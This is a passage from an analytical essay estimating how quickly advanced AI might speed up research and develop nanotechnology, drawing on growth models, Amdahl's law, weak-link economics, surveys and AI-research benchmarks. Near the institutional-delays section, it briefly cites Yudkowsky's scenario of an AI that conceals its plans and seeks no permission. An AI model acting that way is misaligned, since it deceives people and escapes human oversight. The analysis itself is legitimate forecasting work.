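Nobody knows the exponents precisely. The historical record mainly fixes the ratio between them, because heavy duplication and ideas quickly becoming harder to find would both explain why so many extra researchers failed to speed up progress. If there were no duplication (λ = 1), Bloom and colleagues would put β at 3.1 instead of 2.4. There is some reason to expect less duplication among AIs. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of the apparent effect of duplication comes from less able people entering research as the profession grows, a problem that copies of an AI would not have.

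The table shows how the forecast changes under other assumptions. All the figures are based on continuous growth, with progress converted into years at the normal rate of 1.25 per cent.

| Assumption | Years of progress in a decade, conservative scenario | Years of progress in a decade, aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No duplication (λ = 1, β = 3.1) | 320 | 720 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's values (λ = 0.75, β = 2.4) | 280 | 660 |
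| More duplication (λ = 0.5, β = 1.6) | 220 | 590 |
| Far more duplication (λ = 0.25, β = 0.8) | 86 | 370 |
| Ideas harden twice as fast (λ = 0.75, β = 4.8) | 150 | 340 |
| Ideas harden three times as fast (λ = 0.75, β = 7.2) | 105 | 230 |
| Progress follows the logarithm of effort, ideas do not harden | 70 | 130 |
| Progress follows the logarithm of effort, β = 2.4 | 38 | 53 |

The conclusion holds even if the exponents change a lot. Tripling β still gives a century of progress in a decade, though a value that high fits the past badly. With λ at 0.25, below the range MacAskill and Moorhouse think the evidence supports, the conservative scenario falls just short of that.

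The assumptions in the last two rows slow progress much more because they change the form of the equation. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this possibility in a footnote, for which they thank the economist Phil Trammell. Suppose a growing workforce first takes on the tasks that many researchers can share. Eventually only experiments that must happen one after another remain, and extra researchers have almost nothing useful to do. They model this by making progress depend on the logarithm of effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount of speed instead of multiplying it.

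A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times faster than normal, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". The case is weaker than they suggest, because progress reaches this speed only at the end of the decade. It averages about seven times normal over the ten years, which gives 70 years of progress. If ideas also get harder to find at the usual rate, the total falls below 40 years.

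That would still be about four times the normal pace, and few people who doubt the forecast expect even that much. But there is no good way to choose between the two forms from past data, because human research effort rose about twentyfold in 90 years, and a power and a logarithm can look much alike over that range. The conservative scenario applies the equation to an increase 500,000 times larger than the one economists have observed.

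### Can thinking replace equipment?

The basic equation also treats research as if it were all thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this and offer a second version, in which research effort combines thinking (*C*) with physical labour and equipment (*P*):

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

They take the 0.7 from American data showing that about 70 per cent of research and development spending goes to labour. If the physical part does not grow at all, thinking must jump 80-fold at the start and then grow by 57 per cent a year to produce a century of progress in a decade. That is a total increase of about 7,400-fold, which they round up to 10,000. Their conservative scenario exceeds this figure a thousandfold. For this version, the same continuous calculation gives about 170 years of progress in the decade, down from 280.

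This test is less severe than it appears, because in the formula, thinking can replace any amount of equipment. If half the world's laboratories closed, 35 per cent more thinking would make up for the loss. If nine-tenths closed, it would take 2.7 times as much thinking. With ten million times as much thinking, the existing laboratories would support about 80,000 times as much research as they do now. The 70 per cent figure describes how people divide their budgets today, so it is very little evidence of how much a microscope could contribute with ten million times as much thought behind each image.

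A different formula shows how much depends on this:

S = 1 ÷ (0.7/C + 0.3/P)

This formula has the same 70:30 split at the start, but thinking and equipment are poor substitutes for each other. With equipment fixed and an unlimited amount of thinking, research effort could never exceed about 3.3 times its present level. Technology would advance at most two and a half times faster at first, and a decade would bring only about 18 years' worth of progress. To get a century's worth of progress in a decade, the physical side of research would also have to grow nearly 200-fold. Nobody has shown that either this formula or the more generous one is right for research, and the forecast depends heavily on which is used.

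MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical work will slow progress. In addition to the formula, they give several reasons to think that it will not prevent a century's worth of progress in a decade.

One is that total progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance so far that the total would reach a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. They admit that such averages are tricky, since a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy. Still, this is a fair defence of a forecast about technology as a whole. It does less to support a forecast about nanotechnology, because a century of average progress could consist mostly of better software and theorems, with no new way to position atoms.

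They also expect AI to get more out of existing data and to replace some experiments with simulations, especially in biochemistry, materials science and robotics. Their best example is AlphaFold, which has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. They estimate that laboratories working at the existing rate would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had measured over several decades. It shows how far AI can extend a large body of good measurements, and nobody has comparable measurements for diamondoid machinery.

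Where experiments remain necessary, AI could plan them far more carefully. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. This should help a great deal in fields where people now run many badly chosen tests, but less where the right test is already obvious and takes three months to run.

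Their remaining reply is that people would build more equipment. If experiments were holding back a technology worth trillions of dollars, companies would move human workers into laboratories, where AI scientists would direct them, and later replace them with robots. This is the most important reply because it removes the assumption that the capacity to run experiments stays fixed. But the forecast then depends on an industrial explosion, or at least on a rapid expansion of laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that expansion to start fairly gradually, since people would have to help build the first capable robots.

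Amodei reaches a similar position without an equation. He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherently unpredictable systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects all five to hold AI back at first, but he thinks AI would find ways around most of them over time, for example by developing a cell test that replaces a slower animal test. He also thinks AI will probably keep improving itself, but that this will matter less than people imagine once something other than intelligence limits the speed of progress.

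Amodei's discussion of clinical trials includes reasoning that the equations leave out. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. A drug that works very well needs less testing, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. Amodei therefore thinks that better drugs could take about a year from start to finish. That would be much faster than usual, but a drug that needed five attempts in a row would still take five years.

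### What this implies for nanotechnology

None of the four forecasts includes an estimate of how hard molecular nanotechnology would be to develop. MacAskill and Moorhouse list it among the dangerous technologies that a technology explosion might bring, but they give no date. Getting a date from their model requires an estimate of how long people would take to develop nanotechnology at the normal pace. The table converts four possible estimates into times counted from the point at which AI does as much research as people.

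| Time people would need at the normal pace | Conservative scenario, thinking alone | Conservative scenario, equipment fixed (70:30 formula) | Aggressive scenario, thinking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.9 years | 3.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 50 years | 4.1 years | 5.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 100 years | 5.5 years | 7.4 years | 3.0 years |
| 200 years | 8.0 years | 11 years | 4.3 years |

The answers are close together. A technology ten times further away takes less than three times as long to arrive, because research effort is growing so fast that most of the work happens near the end. This is the best argument for expecting a few years rather than decades, since someone who accepts the model does not need to know very precisely how hard nanotechnology is.

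The table assumes, though, that nanotechnology would speed up as much as technology in general, and that extra thinking keeps helping until the last step. Both assumptions are doubtful if nanotechnology needs the several generations of machines that Drexler describes. Ten generations that each took six months to make and test would take five years in any of these scenarios. AI could shorten this by skipping generations or by making and testing each one faster, but not by adding researchers.

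## The view that physical work and institutions set the pace

Supporters of the third view argue that much physical work, like building Drexler's successive generations of machines, has to happen one step at a time, and that organisations, laws and habits also change slowly. They therefore expect even very capable AI to take decades to transform the physical world.

The best-known version of this view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control and expect its effects to arrive slowly, as the effects of electricity and the internet did. They count those as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant.

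### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and adoption, which happen at different speeds. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption happens when people and organisations decide to use them. In a slide presentation, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of a language model that becomes a code editor, which individuals then use to make simple apps. He warns of a large gap between models and products, because testing a model does not show whether products built on it are useful.

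He uses the electrification of factories as a historical example. Owners who only replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. They learned how to do much of this by running factories, and could not have learned it just by having better motors.

There is a similar gap between research and its results. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity growth lagged, according to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the American research organisation EIG. Bloom and colleagues argue that this is because ideas have become harder to find. EIG also points to barriers that keep people from putting ideas into use. If those barriers explain much of the shortfall, the growth equations in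 the previous section are too optimistic, since a vast increase in research effort would produce many designs that nobody builds.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect decades to pass before nanotechnology is mass-produced and changes the world economy. It is a poor reason to expect the first working device to take that long, because a demonstration needs only a suitable laboratory and a few willing people.

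Narayanan and Kapoor also do not quite answer Yudkowsky's question. They regard superintelligence, as usually described, as an incoherent idea, and they reject the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's abilities. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they do not know what would come after it. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the long chain of causes between an AI's abilities and its effects would remain even if AI improved itself. They also acknowledge there that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them.

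More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organisation called STABL. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to matter more than the speed of AI progress.

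They call the opposing view technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will transform society by "obliterating downstream bottlenecks", and link to Amodei's essay as an example. The description fits Yudkowsky better than Amodei, who expects physical and human limits to hold AI back at first.

Kapoor and colleagues are equally critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they call that the starting point of the analysis and ask whether testing could also become faster, perhaps through computer simulation. This brings them closer to the researchers who expect a timeline of a few years. Both groups think that the slow steps matter and that people could shorten them, and the remaining dispute is about how much and how soon. Kapoor and colleagues do not give a number of years.

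### What faster thinking does to a whole project

A general formula gives the gain in cases like the shopping trip that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Suppose thinking takes up a share *s* of a project's time, and AI makes the thinking *k* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much speeding up one part of a program speeds up the whole. Suppose a ten-year project has eight years of thinking and two years of building and testing, so that *s* is 0.8. If AI does the thinking 1,000 times faster, the eight years shrink to about three days, but the building and testing still take two years, so the project goes only about five times faster. If AI also halves the time spent building and testing, the project takes a year and three days, which is about ten times faster.

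The table shows how many times faster the same project becomes under other assumptions.

| Speed of thinking | Physical work unchanged | Physical work takes half as long | Physical work takes a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 3.6 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 100 times faster | 4.8 | 9.3 | 36 |
| 1,000 times faster | 5.0 | 9.9 | 48 |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 5.0 | 10 | 50 |

Once thinking is 100 times faster, speeding it up further saves almost no time unless the physical work also speeds up. To finish this project in a week, an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would spend about three days thinking and have to do the two years of physical work in the other four, roughly 180 times faster than normal.

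The formula assumes that the project keeps the same steps and that thinking and physical work never overlap. It also requires a value for *s*, which nobody has measured for nanotechnology. Research budgets are a poor guide because they count all of a scientist's work as labour, including tasks that involve little thinking, such as moving liquids between tubes. If labour takes 70 per cent of spending but only half of that labour is thought, *s* is 0.35, and infinitely fast thinking would make research only about one and a half times faster.

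The formula also overstates the gain when thinking and experiments overlap. If the researchers in the example did two of their eight years of thinking while experiments were running, the project would have taken them eight years instead of ten. The AI would still need two years, so the gain would be fourfold.

Assuming that the steps stay the same overstates the time needed, probably by more than the other assumption understates it. If thinking took almost no time or effort, people would plan more carefully and run fewer experiments, as engineers who build space probes already do. The two years of physical work in the example would then shrink even without better equipment.

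A laboratory could also spend the money it saved on thinking to speed up everything else. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes this in a model of research as a collection of tasks. When the speeds of the tasks combine as they do in Amdahl's law, and the laboratory divides a fixed budget among them as well as it can, the speed-up becomes:

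1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/√k)²

Here *s* is the share of the budget that goes to the tasks AI improves, and *k* is how much more productive AI makes them. With the same values as before, the gain is almost twentyfold instead of fivefold. However, this formula applies only where more money buys more speed. A laboratory can buy a second microscope or pay for faster delivery, but spending more does not make cells divide sooner. If the steps stay the same, the real gain for a given project should lie between the results of the two formulas.

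### Weak links

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole fields and economies. They call a task a weak link if the final result depends on it and nothing else can easily make up for it.

Benjamin Jones estimates that about a third of research spending goes to things other than labour, such as instruments, buildings and materials. In the case he treats as typical, making all of these infinitely productive would speed up research by a factor of only 2.25. If AI could do this for only half of them, the factor would be 1.44.

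The results change greatly when AI also takes over work that people now do. If machines were infinitely good at their tasks and took over a quarter of human research tasks, research could go at most four times faster. A tenfold acceleration would require them to take over about half, and if they took over 90 per cent, research could go 225 times faster. Jones therefore expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software enormously, but drug development and particle physics perhaps only modestly.

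Jones's evidence that weak links strongly limit research comes partly from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In the median field, the contributions to a project combined roughly as the parts do in Amdahl's law. But that study compared people in research teams, so applying its result to machines is speculative. Jones also points out that his computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that greatly speeding up one task does little by itself, but weaker evidence about an AI that could do nearly all the tasks, including deciding what to calculate.

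In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the idea to the whole American economy. They suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at work that now accounts for a third of national income, or roughly half of all paid work. Output rises by only 18 per cent, because the rest of the economy still limits it.

That figure assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If all of them moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48 per cent. This is still surprisingly small for infinite productivity, but its size depends on how well people and money can move to the weak links.

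Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. In their model, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. They run it at two speeds:

- If machines improve at the average pace of American private business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be if growth stayed constant.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

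The contrast between the two cases is informative, even though infinite income is a sign that a model has stopped describing anything real. Weak links delay rapid growth without ruling it out, and how long they delay it depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti base that speed on history. They also measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement".

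Many of the critics accept the logic but dispute the speed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), for example, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. Both sides could be consistent. An economist who expects AI to remain unable to do a tenth of essential tasks should predict moderate growth, while an AI researcher who expects robots to do those tasks by 2035 should predict faster growth.

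In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates much. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises the published version of that essay. But Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks, because someone who wants to do harm has to break only one link. With nanotechnology, an attacker may need only one working weapon, while thousands of industries must adopt a technology before the economy grows much faster.

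### What the June 2026 forecasts measure

People sometimes cite expert surveys in support of long timelines. A prominent recent one is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked when a commercially available AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 2050. The median answer among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accurate prediction, was 2047.

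Those dates apply only if the milestone arrives this century and most of the panel then agrees that it has. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance. Allowing for the other 20 per cent would move the experts' median to roughly the late 2050s. The experts were also very uncertain, and assuming the milestone arrives this century, they gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

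These forecasts concern when advanced AI will arrive, so they have little bearing on how long nanotechnology would take once AI is capable enough to develop it. They also leave out physical work altogether. The milestone they use fits the question poorly too. It requires success in every occupation, so AI could surpass people at chemistry or engineering years before reaching it. But an AI that only just reached it might fall far short of superintelligence.

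The panel may also have been too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached that success rate on tasks that take 3.1 hours.

A different survey by the institute, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, is more relevant because economists predicted what would follow if AI advanced rapidly. Its rapid scenario includes robots that do housework faster and more reliably than people and perform every task in autonomous factories. Economists gave that scenario a 14 per cent chance of being the closest match to the world in 2030. The median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year under it, compared with 2.5 per cent in the general forecast. The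 difference would make the American economy about 25 per cent larger in 2050.

That is far less than MacAskill and Moorhouse or Cotra would expect from such machines. The economists clearly do not think capable AI and robots would be enough to transform production within a few years. But they were forecasting national output, which could grow by 3.5 per cent a year even if a few laboratories made extraordinary devices.

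### Could an AI redesign the slow steps?

Yudkowsky and Soares, Amodei, and MacAskill and Moorhouse all reply that a capable AI would find ways around the slow steps. The reply is strong where people cause the delay. Laboratories run tests that a careful reading of earlier results would have made unnecessary, wait for parts they should have ordered a month earlier, repeat experiments because of poor records, and leave expensive instruments idle overnight. If half of a project's physical work is wasted in ways like these, better planning alone would halve that work, which is enough for the tenfold gain in the earlier example.

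Improvements can also build on one another, which a formula for a single project leaves out. If ten projects in a row each needed two years of physical work, and the AI could not shorten that work, they would take at least 20 years. If the tools developed in each project halved the physical time of the next, all ten would take about four years. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that a gradual start makes AI like earlier technologies. Compounding would produce such a start, with little visible change for a year or two and rapid change afterwards. The halving would end once projects reached steps that no tool can shorten, and it is unclear how soon that would happen.

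An AI that needs a cell culture, for example, has to wait for it to grow. It might choose a faster-growing organism or use molecules extracted from cells, but it would then have to check that the substitute behaves the same way. Trials in people are harder to avoid, because some harms take years to appear and a simulation can predict only what its makers understand well enough to include.

Getting permits would also take time. An AI could write a flawless application for a new factory in seconds, but officials would still have to review it, neighbours could object, and a court might have to hear the dispute. Unlike physical limits, these delays come from laws and procedures, so a government could remove many of them in an emergency or a race with a rival. It could also add more if the technology frightened people.

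Nanotechnology avoids some of these obstacles. Testing a stiff machine part in a vacuum chamber requires no patients and, after the early protein stage, no living cells. The slow steps would mostly be making each generation of tools and finding out why it failed, and better planning could help a good deal with both. Permits would mainly delay large factories, and only if the developer applied for them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to remain in control of AI, so the institutional delays they describe would apply. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI conceals its plans and asks nobody's permission, so only the physical delays would slow it down.

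## Whether AI itself would improve fast enough

Forecasts that put nanotechnology days or years away count from when AI matches or far surpasses the best human researchers, so they describe the near future only if such an AI arrives soon. Most people who expect this rely on the software feedback loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish this loop from two others, in which AI designs better chips or produces more of them. The software loop could run much faster because it needs only existing computers, while the other two need new equipment and factories.

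### How the loop speeds up or fades

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which speeds up research. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Whether software progress accelerates depends on how many times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, a number researchers call *r*. Performance means how much useful work AI can do on given hardware, and cumulative effort means all the research done so far.

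Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software performance also doubles the research done each year. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling of performance requires cumulative research to double twice. The next doubling then takes four times as much research as the last, but the AI works only twice as fast, so it takes twice as long. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes only 1.41 times as much research and about 0.7 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

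The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. Progress continues but keeps slowing down if *r* is below one, and it accelerates if *r* is above one. The acceleration eventually ends because *r* must fall as software approaches the best the hardware allows.

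A large burst of progress is possible even if *r* is below one, because replacing a human research team with a vast AI workforce would increase research effort all at once. Suppose this cut the time for the first doubling from a year to a month. With *r* at 0.5, each later doubling would take twice as long as the one before, so the next two would take two months and four months. Software would still make three years' progress, at the old pace, in seven months.

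### Forethought's estimates

Forethought, the research group where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, published the best-known estimates of *r* in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). The central estimate is about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. The evidence comes from researchers who measured how much less computing power AI programs have needed each year to reach the same performance, and compared this with the growth of the research effort behind them.

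Small changes in the data can move *r* across the critical value of one. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient in a year, which is 1.3 doublings. *r* would then be 1.3 if research effort doubled over the same year, but 0.83 if it tripled. Nobody has a precise count of the people working on AI algorithms, and a count would ignore differences in skill.

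Forethought also had to estimate how much full automation would speed up research at the start and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Overall, it guesses that there is a 60 per cent chance that the loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress means the recent yearly gains from hardware and software combined, although the loop would have to produce all of it from software. Forethought calls the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and says it puts little faith in the specific numbers.

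Forethought estimated only about a 20 per cent chance that the loop of AI improving AI would deliver ten years of progress in one year. But even three years of progress, starting from an AI that can already do all AI research, could produce a system far beyond human ability.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes an illustration based on an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He estimated that a millionfold improvement in software might turn 30,000 AIs, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times faster than a person, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times faster than a person. Most of the gain would go into the number and ability of the AIs rather than their speed. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a speed of 10,000 times human possible, which is far higher. At 120 times, an AI waiting three days for an experiment would have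 only about a year of thinking time.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

People often object that research in every field becomes less productive over time. A standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) notes that maintaining this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

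This example actually favours the loop. The 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Bloom and colleagues calculated it for 1971 to 2014, when the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes *r* about 5 for chips, so although ideas got harder to find, each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of performance. Progress didn't accelerate, because better chips didn't add chip engineers in the way that better AI software would add AI researchers.

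Other technology looks much less favourable. The same ratio is about 0.3 for the economy as a whole, using the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse take from Bloom and colleagues. The two figures are not directly comparable, since doubling an economy's productivity is a much greater achievement than doubling the number of transistors on a chip. But they show that a high *r* in one field is weak evidence of a high *r* in another.

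### Experiments need chips

The objection about computing hardware is harder to answer. Researchers find out whether an AI method works mainly by training a model with it. If the number of chips stays fixed, a thousand times as many researchers would each have a thousandth as many chips for experiments. This shortage holds back the AI workforce in *AI 2027*.

A shortage of chips could keep the loop from accelerating. Suppose *r* would be 1.2 if researchers and the hardware for experiments grew together. If only the number of researchers grows, and researchers and hardware are weighted 70:30, as in the formula MacAskill and Moorhouse use for research in general, *r* falls to 0.7 × 1.2, or 0.84. Because that is below 1, the loop fades. It would fade sooner if thinking were a poor substitute for experiments.

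One reply is that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. A method that halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability lets a laboratory train twice as many such models. If this were true of every experiment, the usable hardware would in effect grow along with the workforce, and *r* would stay at 1.2. It is true of small experiments, but a test at the largest scale a laboratory can run uses most of its chips however efficient the software is, because the laboratory will use any efficiency gain to train a bigger model. The reply therefore works only to the extent that small experiments predict results at full scale.

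Another reply, a matter of opinion until recently, is that AI could choose experiments better than people do and so need fewer of them.

### Choosing better experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, separately from how well they write code. The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports the result. The eight open-ended tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, or after five days, whichever comes first.

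Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, with the same limits and the same AI programmer, but they could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours has a multiplier of 2.

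Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If this continued for a year, the multiplier would grow 16-fold, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware.

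The quality of the models' results after the full 40 hours, relative to the expert's, improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be real because scores tend to rise slowly late in an attempt, so a model that ends up only somewhat ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Which trend matters more depends on whether a laboratory needs known kinds of improvement sooner or results that experts would not have reached.

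Real AI research is also messier than these tasks, which have a clear measure of success that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The experts never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse too. The models were worse than the best experts at judging whether a small improvement was real or random variation between runs.

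None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. The models mostly combined or adjusted published methods. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, which weakens the evidence for a ceiling on what the models can do. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something. But progress could slow if the loop eventually runs out of published ideas to recombine.

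Two further experiments tested directly whether thinking can replace computing:

- Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Their errors had fallen about halfway from those of a simple guess, that the score would not change, to the minimum that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90 per cent of the gap by late 2030.
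- Claude Opus 5.0 had to think at much greater length between experiments. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 for 53 per cent more money, though the confidence interval includes no gain at all.

So thought does replace some experiments in AI research, and it is getting better at doing so, but gradually.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Kokotajlo and colleagues. This raised the model's estimate of the chance that improving research judgement alone would make AI progress keep accelerating from 51 to 88 per cent, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that frontier laboratories would see the same rate of improvement on far larger experiments.

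The results of a second model, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, depend more on how much work people still do. With the TasteVal trend added, the loop sustains itself under most of the model's assumptions, but only if AI runs the entire laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under the more optimistic half of those assumptions. If experiments also take more than about 30 per cent of spending, the loop doesn't sustain itself under any of them.

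### How much of the work AI already does

The share of AI research that humans still do is therefore very important. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) is the most detailed account of it from inside a leading company. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, finished research tasks without human help.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
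|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the time bands are based on estimates of human effort. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

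These are observations of ordinary work, so nobody controlled which tasks the agents received. Researchers who learned what agents do well may have sent them more of those tasks, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. They may also have tried more ambitious tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's previous report, in September, had similar problems. Its success charts left out uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. Each researcher was running a record number of experiments, but the company's supply of chips had also grown. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report still needed a person to step in (see Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

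A success rate of 46 per cent does not measure how much faster research goes. By Amdahl's law, even agents that instantly did 46 per cent of all the work would make research at most 1.85 times faster. Checking the agents' work and redoing failed tasks would reduce the gain, while running many agents at once could increase it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI ran up agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day, but that the company still calls people central to AI development.

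Deciding what to work on may be the last part of research to be automated. TasteVal doesn't test this, because every task starts with a problem that someone has already chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models to choose the better of two research proposals in AI safety. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers was not necessarily wrong.

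*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, also found that agents struggle without a well-defined goal. Its authors call the result tentative and plan to test newer models on a larger sample. They acknowledge being known for doubting rapid self-improvement, and they recruited collaborators who don't all share that view.

### Has AI progress already sped up?

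There are signs that AI progress has already sped up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible cause. In the documents for its share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed it already, after reading the public version of an investigation of the company by METR, where she works. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

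A doubling of speed is consistent with either a loop with *r* above one or a one-off gain as agents take over routine programming. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see whether each further doubling of performance takes less time than the last while the supply of chips stays constant. No company has held its chip supply constant, and none is likely to do so just to run this test.

Still, given the evidence from 2026, it is hard to argue that AI will remain a minor help in AI research. The evidence gives some support to forecasts of superintelligence within a few years, but less to any particular date.

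### From AI research to chemistry

Fast gains in AI research do not by themselves show that AI will make fast gains in chemistry or engineering. AI research is unusually easy to automate because the experiments are computer programs. An agent can start one without handling any materials, copy it exactly, and often get a score within minutes. A chemist may have to make a compound before testing it, and an unexpected result could come from the chemistry, an impurity or a badly adjusted instrument.

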